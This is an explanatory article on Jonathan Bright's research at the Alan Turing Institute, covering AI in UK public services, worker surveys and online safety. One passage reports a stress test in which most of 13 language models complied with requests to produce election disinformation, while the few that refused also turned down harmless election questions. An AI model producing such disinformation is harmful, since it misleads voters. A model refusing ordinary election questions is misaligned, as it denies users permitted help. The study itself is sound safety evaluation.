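# Jonathan Bright's research on AI in public services at the Alan Turing Institute

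## Bright's two teams and the questions they studied

Jonathan Bright is a political scientist who studies how governments use data and artificial intelligence (AI). He headed two research teams at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. One team, on AI in public services, estimated how much government work AI could take over and surveyed teachers, nurses, social workers and other public employees on whether they already used AI. The other team worked on online safety, which covers abuse, disinformation and other online harms.

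Bright came to the Turing from the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department. Oxford made him an associate professor in December 2020, according to the institute's *Oxford academics achieve Associate Professor status* (2020). His institute profile lists his research interests as how digital technology changes political participation and how new kinds of data could help local and national governments make better decisions. His jobs at the Turing closely match those interests. A speaker biography from MIT Technology Review gives his titles there as Head of AI for Public Services and Head of Online Safety.

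### The institute and its Public Policy Programme

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a public research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, founded the Turing in 2015, according to Cambridge's data science centre (C2D3, *The Alan Turing Institute*). By 2019 it was a network of 13 universities, Civil Service World reported (Trendall, 2019).

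Both of Bright's teams were part of the institute's Public Policy Programme, which began in May 2018 and aimed to help governments innovate with data-intensive technology. The institute states that public funds paid for all of the programme's research. UKAuthority's *Promoting data science and AI in public policy* puts the programme's staff at about 50 researchers and lists four tasks: informing policy decisions with data science and AI, improving public services, working out the ethics of both technologies, and contributing to the rules that govern them. Because the programme had central funding, its researchers could respond fairly quickly when a department brought them a problem, and they did some projects for free.

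Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu set up the programme. Margetts, a political scientist, had directed the Oxford Internet Institute from 2011 to 2018 (Oxford Internet Institute, *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme*, 2018). She ran the Turing programme until June 2025 (Pearson's interview with her, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*). Her first degree was in mathematics, and she worked as a programmer before she turned to politics. She recalls in the Political Quarterly (2025) version of the interview that "nobody ever mentioned computers" on her master's course in public administration, although she assumed that government must be full of them.

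Dorobantu was the programme's deputy director and later its co-director. In 2019 she told Trendall that governments should not treat AI as a way to save money, because a government with that aim would invest too little to make the technology work. She wanted them to focus on better services and policy. Bright's team later put productivity near the centre of its agenda. Raising productivity is different from cutting costs, though a finance ministry can easily confuse the two.

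A short European Commission biography of Bright describes the public services team as specialists in how machine learning and AI could improve government services. Saba Esnaashari was a data scientist on the team, with degrees in computer science and economics, according to a Terrapinn conference page. Youmna Hashem and John Francis co-wrote the team's 2023 survey of public sector workers, and Hashem also worked on its successor. Vincent Straub led an early paper on how to think about AI in government. Deborah Morgan, who contributed to that paper and to the 2023 survey, was also attached to a doctoral centre for accountable AI at the University of Bath. Florence Enock, a social psychologist, belonged to the online safety team but worked on both teams' research.

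### Two decades of computers, little productivity

The puzzle behind the public services research is why UK public service productivity grew so little while government ran one digital transformation programme after another. Public service productivity is the amount of service produced per unit of labour, goods and capital. It grew by an average of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, according to official statistics cited in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024). That compounds to about 4.5% over the 22 years. In several service areas, productivity stood still or fell.

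Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) report in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* that productivity grew by 1.4% in 2023 but was still around 4% below its pre-pandemic level. Compared with the earlier figure, this means public services had lost nearly all the productivity they gained after 1997.

Bright and colleagues leave open two explanations for what went wrong. Public bodies may never have taken much advantage of digital technology, or they may have adopted it and got little extra output in return. More adoption would fix only the first problem. Esnaashari and colleagues point to old computer systems, regulation and organisational inertia, which could cause either. The national average cannot show which explanation is right, or how productivity would have changed without the digital programmes. It is also a rough measure, since most public services have no market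 price and statisticians must estimate their output by other means.

The team hoped AI could take on much of the paperwork in public services, giving skilled staff more time for the work they trained for. Bright and colleagues cite an estimate by Viechnicki and Eggers that the average civil servant spends up to 30% of working time on documenting information and other basic administration. The team then estimated how many government transactions and how much working time AI might affect, and asked workers what was happening in practice.

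### Three kinds of AI, and who decides to use them

Because the term "AI" is too broad to be useful in a questionnaire, Bright and colleagues divided it into three kinds for the 2023 worker survey. The 2025 follow-up survey used the same three.

Generative AI produces text or images in response to a request. The standard example is ChatGPT, which a worker can ask to draft a reply to an email or summarise a document. Decision-support AI predicts, recommends or ranks to help a person decide. For example, a hospital system can help staff triage patients arriving in the emergency room based on their symptoms. Perceptive AI processes images or sound. An example is facial recognition software that checks whether an applicant's photo meets the rules for a passport.

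The researchers divided the software into three kinds based on what it does, and also because each kind reaches the workplace by a different route. Individual nurses or passport officers can't introduce triage or facial recognition systems on their own. Usually, a central body defines a problem, chooses and buys a system to address it, and then gives that system to its staff. This can go badly, as it did with the UK's first COVID-19 app. As Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Artificial intelligence in government*, the government announced the app in 2020 and abandoned it within months in favour of a better system from technology companies.

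Generative AI reversed the sequence. Anyone with an internet connection can open ChatGPT, often for free, and try it on any task they have. The worker finds the problem, picks the tool and judges the result, and the employer may never know. This is bottom-up adoption, in which workers start using a tool without waiting for their employer to buy or introduce it. The team asked about all three kinds of AI in one survey, so they could compare a technology that spreads this way with two that mostly do not.

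The distinction is not perfectly clear. For instance, an employer may have already paid for Microsoft Copilot as part of an office software package, while the worker still decides whether to use it for a particular report.

Bright's team connected bottom-up adoption to an older idea in public administration, the street-level bureaucrat. This is a public employee, such as a teacher, nurse or social worker, who deals directly with citizens and has some discretion over how to do so. Rules never cover every case, so much of what citizens experience as "the government" is the judgement of these employees. Bright and colleagues cite research in which discretion benefited service users and research in which the bureaucrats themselves valued it. They infer that a tool workers choose and adapt to their own needs might work better than one imposed from above.

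That is a reasonable conjecture, though the research they cite was about discretion in general, not AI. Bottom-up adoption also has drawbacks. If every teacher or social worker uses a different tool in a different way, citizens with the same needs may get different treatment, and Bright and colleagues worry in particular about the public sector's duty of equality. Esnaashari and colleagues add that a worker who is free to choose a tool must also judge its risks alone, and managers may respond to the time it saves by expecting more. This last point matters for the productivity puzzle, because whether a worker who finishes early helps another patient, goes home on time or fills in another form depends on the organisation, and bottom-up adoption does not change the organisation.

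### Two earlier works

Bright had encountered the barriers to top-down adoption before he joined the Turing. From May 2017 to August 2018 he worked on *Data Science in Local Government*, a Google-funded project at the Oxford Internet Institute on why some cities adopt data science methods and others do not. It started from cases such as Cardiff, which used Vodafone's telephone data to help manage traffic.

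*Data Science for Local Government* (Bright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2019) drew on documents, a nationwide survey of local authorities and interviews with more than 30 practitioners. It used "data science" to mean new techniques of analysis and decision-making, such as machine learning, together with new sources of data, such as social media or mobile phone records (definition reprinted on The Living Library's page about the work). It collected dozens of examples that other councils could copy, but its main finding was that councils still rarely used data science. Budgets were very tight, and few councils were willing to take on projects that might fail.

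Both obstacles apply to projects, which a council has to fund and somebody has to answer for if they go wrong. A council officer who tries a free chatbot on a committee report faces neither, at least at first. This is a large part of why ChatGPT looked so different to people who had studied digital government for years.

The other early work was theoretical. Straub and colleagues, including Bright and Margetts, thought that researchers on AI in government were talking past one another. Computer scientists wrote about performance and computation while social scientists wrote about ethics and governance, and different fields used words such as "comprehensibility" and "intelligibility" for much the same thing.

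To map the confusion, the researchers took search terms from seven influential articles and retrieved the first 1,000 results for work published since 2018. They kept the most cited quarter, removed books and natural science articles, and added the original seven, for a total of 99 articles. They then used software to pick out candidate keywords, checked these by hand and kept 69. Finally, they counted which terms appeared together and found five clusters, including one about public expectations and another about trust and transparency.

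On this basis they proposed three concepts for describing any government AI system: operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence. They used these as the dimensions of a typology and linked each to emerging technical standards for measuring AI. The map depends heavily on the choice of starting articles and the citation cut-off, and Straub and colleagues say they did not aim for a complete review. The paper's more lasting contribution may be to treat an AI system in government as a combination of software, staff and institution, so that the same program can work well in one office and badly in another. The worker surveys cover the staff side of that combination.

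### The online safety team

Bright headed both the online safety team and the public services team, which shared some staff. Enock held a post in online safety, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Florence Enock* page, but she also co-wrote the 2023 survey of public sector workers. Tvesha Sippy led a survey on deepfakes and later helped write the multi-country worker survey. Both teams used online questionnaires and studied how ordinary people encounter AI and other digital technology, but their subjects were otherwise separate.

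The programme was interested in the area before Bright arrived. In 2019 Margetts was already leading a project on AI and hate speech, as Trendall reported, while Bright was tracking divisive and misleading content at Oxford, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Jonathan Bright* page. At the Turing, the team worked on the Online Harms Observatory, a dashboard developed with the communications regulator Ofcom. A related analysis, also with Ofcom, found in 2022 that seven in ten Premier League footballers faced abuse on Twitter, according to the Alan Turing Institute. In more technical work, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied in *DoDo Learning* how well software that detects abuse of one group of public figures detects abuse of another.

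**Safety tools.** UK law now requires large platforms to give users tools to protect themselves. In *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked whether people use them. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,067 UK adults about seven tools, choosing the sample to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of those surveyed, 67% had seen content they considered harmful. More than 90% knew that they could react to harm by blocking or unfollowing someone, but only 40% knew that they could try to avoid it by switching off the algorithm that selects their feed.

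About 86% of respondents knew they could report content to the platform, and about 60% of those had tried it. Only 18% of users said they were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with more than 60% for blocking, which works immediately, whereas a report depends on the platform to act.

People who had seen or received harmful content were more likely to have used blocking, unfollowing or reporting, a pattern Bright and colleagues call "learning the hard way". A single survey cannot establish whether the exposure came first, and the effects are smaller than they sound. Bright and colleagues describe women as 58% more likely than men to have blocked someone, but that figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is a difference in odds. If 80% of men who know about blocking have used it, 58% higher odds would put women at about 86%.

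A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI imitates a real person. For *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, weeks before a general election. Of those surveyed, 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes, 8.1% had made one, and 34.1% said they had seen one of a politician.

Because memory is unreliable here, the researchers showed people descriptions of six political deepfakes that had circulated and five that the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1% claimed to remember a real one and 3.5% an invented one. The paper gives the difference as 5.7%, which is an estimate of true recall. This corrects for false memories but not for cases in which someone saw a deepfake and took it for real. It is also an average over six deepfakes, so the share of people who had seen at least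 one of them could well be higher. Still, in June 2024 worry about political deepfakes was far more common than memory of the best-known examples.

**Election disinformation.** In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would help someone run a covert campaign. They gave 13 models 2,200 malicious requests, for example to spread a false voting date in a particular area or a made-up accusation against a member of parliament. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections.

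The researchers then ran experiments with 2,340 participants to see whether people could tell AI-generated text from human writing. For most of the models released since 2022, participants failed more than half the time. The researchers did not test whether the text changed anyone's mind or vote. The models dated from 2019 to 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

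## Estimating how much government work AI could do

Bright's public services team twice estimated how much government work AI could take over. In 2024 the researchers counted what central government does for citizens and scored how repetitive the work is, and their headline figure was 84% of complex transactions. In 2025 they used diaries in which public employees had recorded their working days. The headline figure from that study was 41% of working time, which is not directly comparable with a share of transactions.

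### Counting transactions

The UK government publishes no official list of its services, so Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024), in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, started from an unofficial list maintained by civil servants who work on digital services. It gave them 377 services from 57 central departments and agencies. They then tried to find out how many transactions each service handles in a year. A transaction is a recorded exchange of information, money, permission or goods between a service user and a government body, such as a passport application.

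They found transaction volumes for 118 services. The figures came from the Performance Platform (a government website that published transaction counts until 2017), older statistics from the team behind it, and, in a few cases, a web search. Many of the volumes are therefore several years older than the list of services.

The other 259 services had no usable record, largely because services change so often. Some had appeared only with Brexit or the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers estimated these volumes with a regression, a statistical model that predicts a service's transactions from its type and the number of visits to its webpage. The model fit the services with known counts well, explaining 81% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.81). But those services include most of the busiest ones, so the model may do worse on small, new services.

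The total came to about 965 million transactions a year, which the paper's abstract rounds to "one billion transactions". More than 600 million of them come from one service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", partly because number-plate cameras and car insurers query it constantly. The median service handles about 44,000 transactions a year, while the mean is over 2.5 million.

The researchers went through all 377 services by hand and picked out 201 in which officials must make a decision, such as whether to grant a licence. They left out services such as look-ups, which don't need an official. The 201 decision-based services handle about 143 million transactions a year, 15% of the total, and the estimate of what AI could do covers only these services.

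About 99 million of the 965 million transactions come from the regression, and Straub and colleagues conclude that errors in the model matter little. That is right for the total, but less clearly right for the more important figure of 143 million, which excludes the enormous vehicle look-up. If even half of the modelled transactions belong to decision-based services, the regression supplies about a third of the 143 million.

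### The automatability score

To judge how much of this work a machine could do, the team borrowed a method from labour economics. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed that the easiest tasks to computerise are routine ones, which are repetitive and follow explicit rules. Economists have since scored occupations by their share of routine tasks. Straub and colleagues scored services instead, so they could consider what AI could do for one part of a job without assuming that the whole job would disappear.

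The researchers worked from a list of 193 tasks in the International Standard Classification of Occupations. For each service, at least one researcher read the webpage and guidance, followed the steps an applicant would take, and inferred what officials must do to handle the application. If a form asks for proof of address, for example, an official presumably has to check it. The services averaged 7.1 tasks each. The most common tasks were clerical, such as filing documents and checking that information was accurate, and each of these appeared in more than 100 services.

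The researchers then labelled each task as routine or non-routine, following earlier research, and combined the labels into the Automatability of Service Tasks (AST) index:

raw score = (routine tasks − non-routine tasks) ÷ all tasks

The raw score runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 moves it onto a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, a hypothetical licence application that requires six routine tasks and two non-routine ones has a raw score of (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5 and a rescaled score of (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The rescaled score is the share of tasks that are routine, here six out of eight.

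This invented service would just qualify as "highly automatable", because the researchers used a threshold of 0.75, taken from earlier literature. Of the 201 services, 149 reached it, and they account for 84% of the 143 million transactions. Sixty-six services scored 1, meaning the researchers found no non-routine tasks in them. The 70 services that scored 0.9 or more account for roughly 90 million transactions, or 63% of the total.

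All 20 services from the two driving agencies, which issue licences and run tests, passed the threshold. Services for benefits, childcare and national security tended to score lowest. Appealing against a visa decision was among the least automatable services.

The results are sensitive to the threshold. At 0.5, 200 of the 201 services would pass, and at 1 only a third would. The results are also sensitive to single labels, because most services have few tasks. If a researcher relabelled one of the six routine tasks in the invented example, its score would fall to 0.625 and none of its transactions would count as "highly automatable". A service with seven tasks, close to the average, passes only if it has no more than one non-routine task.

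### One minute per transaction

The paper's best-known figure is a saving of about 1,200 person-years of work every year. The highly automatable services handle about 120 million transactions (84% of 143 million), and saving one minute on each would save 2 million hours. A full-time UK employee works about 1,690 hours a year (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks), and 2 million hours divided by 1,690 is roughly 1,200.

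The arithmetic is sound, but the one minute saved per transaction is an assumption, because nobody timed transactions with and without AI. The total saving would be about 6,000 person-years if AI saved five minutes per transaction, and 200 if it saved ten seconds. Straub and colleagues use the one-minute figure to illustrate the scale of the opportunity, which is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake it for a finding.

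Straub and colleagues call the opportunity "huge". By their rough count, the bodies that run the highly automatable services employ about 75,500 administrative officers and assistants in service delivery. A saving of 1,200 person-years is 1.6% of that workforce. This percentage is only a guide, because the count has gaps and includes staff who work on other things. Even so, to transform these departments, AI would have to save far more than one minute per transaction, or save time on work that the researchers did not count.

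The study excludes local government, the NHS and the police, and covers only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. Straub and colleagues are confident that a full count would reach tens of billions of transactions, but acknowledge lacking the data to show it.

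In Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*, Bright estimated that cutting one minute from each transaction would save "hundreds of thousands of hours" a year, compared with the paper's estimate of 2 million. He added that automating accurately and responsibly would take a lot of work.

### What the score leaves out

The most serious gap is that the researchers did not measure how much of the work is already automated. The services with the highest scores are the most likely to run on ordinary software already, because they follow explicit rules that such software can apply. Where they do, AI may not save any more time.

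The labels make this problem worse. They draw on *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content* (Mihaylov and Tijdens, 2019), which classifies tasks as routine or non-routine according to whether computer-controlled technology could replace them. A high AST score therefore mostly means that computers could already do the work, and has little to do with recent advances in AI. If officials still check and file forms by hand, the obstacle is presumably something other than the technology, such as old systems or a lack of money, which better AI would not necessarily fix.

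The researchers also relied on desk research, without input from the organisations that run the services. They inferred what officials do from webpages that show what applicants must do, so they could easily have missed steps that applicants never see, such as internal fraud checks.

Finally, the index gives every task equal weight, because the researchers had no data on how long each one takes. If each of the six routine tasks in the invented licence application took one minute and each of the two judgements took 27 minutes, the whole application would take an hour. The score would still be 0.75, but automating all the routine work would save only six minutes, or 10% of the time.

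Services are introduced and withdrawn over time, but more than 100 of them need someone to verify information and file documents. Straub and colleagues recommend starting by automating such general procedures rather than individual services. That advice does not depend on the threshold or the assumed minute.

### A second score for generative AI

The AST index treats non-routine tasks as hard to automate, but generative AI makes that assumption doubtful. ChatGPT can, for example, draft a reply to an unusual enquiry.

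The team therefore designed a second rubric, Potential for Generative AI, which grades a service as having no, low, medium or high potential. To choose a grade, the researchers considered the service's tasks, how staff organise the work and what tools they use. "Potential" covers both helping an official and replacing one, so a high grade does not mean the service could run without staff.

Straub and colleagues applied the rubric to 20 services that scored below 0.75 on the AST index and that the government had prioritised. Fourteen received a medium grade. Only one, the service landlords use to register for an exemption from minimum energy efficiency standards, received a high grade. They conclude that generative AI makes more automation possible than the share of routine tasks would suggest.

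They are probably right, but this exercise is weak evidence for their claim. The 20 services were not a random sample of the 52 below the threshold, and the researchers did not test a model on any of the tasks. The grades reflect what informed people thought the technology could do by 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, so the same people would probably give higher grades today.

### From transactions to working time

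Better estimates required data on how long public employees spend on each activity. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had gathered such data in a pilot survey from 2 to 12 February 2024. It asked public sector workers to choose two of their working days and keep an online diary for the full 24 hours of each. They recorded their main activity in ten-minute blocks, and anything else they did at the same time. 40% of those invited took part, and these 1,915 people submitted 3,005 usable diaries. ONS weighted the diaries by age, sex, region, sector and pay to match the public sector workforce in Great Britain.

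The diaries were part of an official review of how to measure public service productivity. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), the review worked with the Department for Transport to commission research from the Turing, and this research also included developing AI prototypes. In *Mapping the Potential*, Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) matched the activities in the diaries to what generative AI could do.

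The researchers adapted a 2023 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues for estimating how language models might affect the labour market. The rubric measures exposure, a judgement that AI could reduce the time a task takes. Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* that the researchers scored each of 91 activities between 0 and 1, considering how complex it is, how much it depends on dealing with people and how much an error would matter.

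The researchers then combined the scores with the time people spent on each activity. For example, according to a government press release of June 2025, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons, and AI could support up to 75% of that. Lesson planning would add up to about 75 minutes a day to the total time that AI could support.

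*Mapping the Potential* estimates that generative AI could support activities that take up about 41% of public sector working time. The share was highest in education, at 49%, and lowest in healthcare, at 33%. Although teachers spend much of the day in front of a class, they also plan lessons, mark work and write reports. The share was 38% for frontline workers and 46% for everyone else. This gap is fairly small, which fits one ONS interview participant's complaint that "we don't nurse anymore, we just input stuff into a computer."

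The diaries correct two weaknesses of the transactions paper, because the weights reflect the time that people reported and the information comes from public employees instead of webpages. They also cover schools, hospitals and police forces, but they give less detail about individual services. The ONS list of activities has a single item for "Emails", so an email that books a meeting room gets the same score as one that tells a family about a decision on their mother's care.

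The 41% and 84% figures are compatible because they count work differently. If a service has an AST score of 0.75, all its transactions count towards the 84%, even though officials spend some of their time on non-routine tasks. If an activity has an exposure score of 0.75, only three quarters of its minutes seem to count towards the 41%. The technology also differs, since the AST index concerns work that follows fixed rules, while the exposure score concerns work a language model could help with.

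### Why "could support" does not mean "would save"

The exposure score measures how much working time AI could support, not how much it could save, so the 41% does not mean that AI could free up two days of a five-day week. A nurse who uses AI to draft a letter to a patient still has to explain what the letter should cover, check the draft and correct it. AI has supported the whole letter, but it may have saved half the time, or none if the draft was poor.

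*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapts the same rubric and counts an activity as exposed if a language model would save at least 25% of the time it takes with existing tools. A job could therefore be 100% exposed even if AI saved only a quarter of its hours. Hashem and colleagues used a graded score instead, but it is also a judgement about AI's potential, not a measurement of time.

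The press release reported 41% of time as 41% of "tasks", which is a different quantity, since one long task can take as much time as 20 short ones. It also stated that AI could cut the effort civil servants put into email by over 70%. If that figure is an exposure score, as the 75% for lesson planning appears to be, it means that AI could help with most of the work on email, not that half an hour of email would shrink to nine minutes.

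ONS did not adjust the diaries for working patterns, and it warns that the daily averages cannot be added up into weekly or annual totals. Multiplying 41% by the annual public sector wage bill would therefore go against that warning, even if AI saved every minute of exposed work. Werner also points out that the report did not assess what adoption would cost.

Exposure also poorly predicts whether people will use the technology. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, based on a US survey, found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. In most of them, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. There may also be exposed work that AI should not do. *Mapping the Potential* urges particular care with sensitive information and with decisions that affect a person's liberty or wellbeing.

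Researchers have to observe people working with and without AI to measure how much time it saves. Asking workers to estimate the savings is an easier substitute. Quality also matters, because writing a report faster is not a productivity gain if the report is worse. AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial with treatment and control groups that recorded both how long people took and the quality of their work.

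Even a measured saving on one task may not reduce total work. In Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank, says there is often "some kind of rebound effect", in which new demand appears. If letters become quicker to write, an office may send more of them.

Some administrative work is also worth the time it takes. Workers interviewed alongside the ONS survey generally thought most of their administrative work was essential, although they disliked how much of it there was. One teacher described looking closely at a student to write a report, and said, "I think it informs my teaching as well." A language model could draft that report in seconds, but the teacher would then know less about the student.

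## Asking public sector workers whether they use AI

Before publishing either of those estimates, Bright's team asked public sector workers in the UK whether they were already using AI. The team surveyed 938 people who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys.

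Of these workers, 22% used generative AI in their jobs and 45% knew it was used in their area of work. Use was highest in universities (36%) and schools (31%), followed by the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%) and social care (11%). Fewer used decision-support AI (10%) or perceptive AI (9%), although both had been around for much longer.

Nearly 60% of generative AI users did so at least once a week. ChatGPT was the most common tool, named by 63% of them, followed by Google's Bard at 5%. Men were about 50% more likely than women to use generative AI, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60. Teachers used it for lesson materials, and an IT technician used it to answer common queries. One respondent wrote, "I use ChatGPT, when I am overwhelmed with work".

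### Who answered which question

Two of the survey's best-known results come from a small part of the sample. According to the paper's abstract, 61% of respondents trusted the output of generative AI and 32% had clear guidance on it at work. The appendix shows that the researchers put these questions only to the 209 people who used generative AI, so the 32% amounts to about 67 people. The trust figure is also unsurprising, since people who distrust a tool are less likely to use it. The survey can't show whether the other 729 workers had clear guidance, or whether a lack of it had discouraged them from using the technology.

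The 22% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers asked respondents about their own use only if they had first said that such systems were in use in their area of work. A social worker who took this to mean official systems could have answered "no" and never been asked about their own use.

All 938 respondents estimated how much of their week they spent on bureaucracy. Those who thought AI could reduce it then estimated by how much. NHS staff put bureaucracy at almost 50% of their time and thought AI could bring it below 30%, which would free up about one day a week. The abstract attributes this saving to generative AI, but the question was about AI in general. Most of the NHS staff had never used generative AI at work, so the figure is better evidence of how much they disliked paperwork than of how much the technology could reduce it.

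Only 16% of respondents worried that AI would eventually replace them, although the figure was 25% in universities, where use was highest.

### The 2025 survey

In March 2025 Esnaashari and colleagues again used Prolific to run a survey, this time a larger one covering the whole public sector. They questioned 3,362 workers in the UK, the USA, South Africa and seven EU countries.

| | UK | EU | USA | South Africa |
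|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 999 | 568 | 950 | 845 |
| Have used generative AI at work | 55% | 65% | 70% | 84% |
| Have used decision-support AI | 25% | 26% | 32% | 62% |
| Have used perceptive AI | 19% | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| Say their organisation has adopted AI | 36% | 19% | 32% | just over 50% |

The researchers did not weight the samples to match each country's workforce. In South Africa 52% of respondents were under 30, compared with 12% in the UK, and young people everywhere use AI more. The EU column combines seven countries with between 59 and 91 respondents each, all of whom had to answer in English. The ranking of the four regions therefore does not reliably show how their public sectors compare.

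People mostly used generative AI for office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to edit documents or to write and review reports. In social welfare and housing, where overall use was lowest, it was popular for meeting minutes. Work directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. Frontline workers had taken up generative AI at least as much as their colleagues, but they seem to have used it mainly for paperwork.

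Supervisors were more likely to use AI than other staff (77% against 62%). ChatGPT was still the most popular tool, with Microsoft Copilot now second and Google Gemini third.

### From 22% to 55%

Esnaashari and colleagues say UK use of generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. Use almost certainly grew, but the two figures measure different things.

The 22% covers people who were using generative AI at the time, while the 55% also includes people who had used it at work and stopped. Across all four regions, 63% of respondents were using some kind of AI and another 11% had stopped. If UK users of generative AI had stopped at the same rate, about 47% of the UK sample would have been current users.

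The wider range of jobs in the second survey probably did not inflate the increase. People in education were among the heaviest users, and they made up 43% of the 2023 sample but 29% of the UK sample in 2025.

Between the surveys, UK use of decision-support AI rose from 10% to 25% and use of perceptive AI from 9% to 19%. Proportionally, use of both grew nearly as fast as use of generative AI, which is odd because workers can rarely introduce decision-support or perceptive systems themselves. Changes in the survey questions may explain part of the growth in all three.

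The definitions are one possible explanation. The 2025 survey's published definitions match those from the team's earlier survey of doctors. They describe perceptive AI as software that predicts things like missed appointments or staffing levels, whereas in 2023 the term meant systems that process images or sound. If respondents saw the published wording, the two figures for perceptive AI refer to different technologies.

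Using Prolific is a bigger problem for estimating how many people use AI. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults on the platform in December 2025, with a sample balanced by age, gender and region, and found that 92.7% had used an AI chatbot. They cite a study by the polling company Ipsos for the BBC that put the figure at 58% of the public. Weekly use was almost twice as high on Prolific, at about 68% compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that people on Prolific are probably more digitally engaged than the general population.

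Both surveys of public sector workers used Prolific, so this bias casts more doubt on the 55% figure than on the direction of the trend. The true UK figure for March 2025 could be well below half.

A newer survey, *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024), found that 20% of 1,006 UK general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) were using generative AI in clinical practice in February 2024. The share reached 25% in a 2025 survey, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). This growth is much slower than the Turing surveys suggest, although a GP who uses ChatGPT only for a staff rota would not count as a clinical user.

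### Adoption without the employer

In every region, more workers had used generative AI than said their organisation had adopted AI. The difference is the minimum level of bottom-up adoption, which would apply if everyone who reported adoption by their organisation had also used generative AI. At least 46% of EU respondents and 19% of UK respondents had therefore used it without knowing of any adoption by their organisation.

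The gap between individual use and organisational adoption varies by profession. In UK education, 70% of respondents had used some form of AI and 27% said their organisation had adopted it. In economic and financial management, the figures were 58% and 53%, but only about 40 UK respondents worked in that field.

These are workers' impressions of their employers, and they can be mistaken. A hospital porter may not know that the radiologists use AI to read scans. A worker who does know may say the hospital has adopted AI, but still have to decide alone whether ChatGPT is safe to use for a patient letter.

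More than half of all respondents, and 65% of those in the UK, said there was not enough guidance on using AI. The UK government had published its Generative AI Framework for HM Government in January 2024, but only 8% of UK respondents had heard of it. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that existing guidance does not reach workers.

The government wrote the framework mainly for its own departments, and only 21% of the UK sample worked in central government, so a teacher, for example, had little reason to be among the 8% who knew it. Some respondents also seem to have guessed, since 9% of those in the US and nearly 30% of those in South Africa claimed to know the British framework. Some UK respondents presumably guessed too, which would put real awareness below 8%. The Turing researchers had used invented examples in the deepfake survey to estimate false recall, and an invented framework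 would have let them do the same here.

### Doctors

The team's survey of doctors shows more clearly what is missing when workers adopt AI on their own. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, supported the survey and later commissioned interviews with some respondents who used AI, according to its *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*.

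For *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (2025), Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues contacted a random sample of about 30,000 doctors on the UK medical register instead of using Prolific. They weighted the replies by age, gender, registration status and where the doctors had qualified. This is a better method, but only 929 doctors replied, about 3%, and those interested in AI may have been keener to take part.

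Between December 2023 and January 2024, 29% of the doctors said they had used some form of AI in the previous year, and 16% said they had used generative AI. That is close to the 17% of NHS staff who reported using generative AI in the Prolific survey a few weeks earlier. The agreement is mildly reassuring, even though the Prolific survey covered NHS staff of all kinds, not only doctors.

Another 16% had used diagnostic decision-support systems, which help doctors identify conditions or predict risk. The researchers asked AI users about the system they used most often, and the answers differed sharply:

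| Agreed that... | Diagnostic support users (126) | Generative AI users (113) |
|---|---|---|
| It has increased my productivity | 45% | 62% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 19% |
| I have had sufficient training on it | 56% | 15% |
| I know how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 20% |
| I could explain its outputs to patients | 70% | 34% |

Hospitals normally buy diagnostic systems and can train staff when they introduce them, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT without any training. Some of the difference may also come from the technology, since a system with one narrow purpose is easier to explain than a chatbot. Still, the doctors who found their tool most useful for productivity were also the least prepared to use it safely.

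GPs gave similar answers in the 2025 survey. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports that 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, and only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. About 95% had no professional training in using it at work.

### More productive, or just busier?

In the 2025 survey of four regions, 79% of users said generative AI had improved their productivity, and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. However, 29% said it had increased what was expected of them.

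Esnaashari and colleagues treat the 29% as surprisingly low in the abstract, where they ask how transformative AI can be if so few people face higher expectations. In the discussion they treat it as worryingly high, because employers may be demanding more work to fill the time saved.

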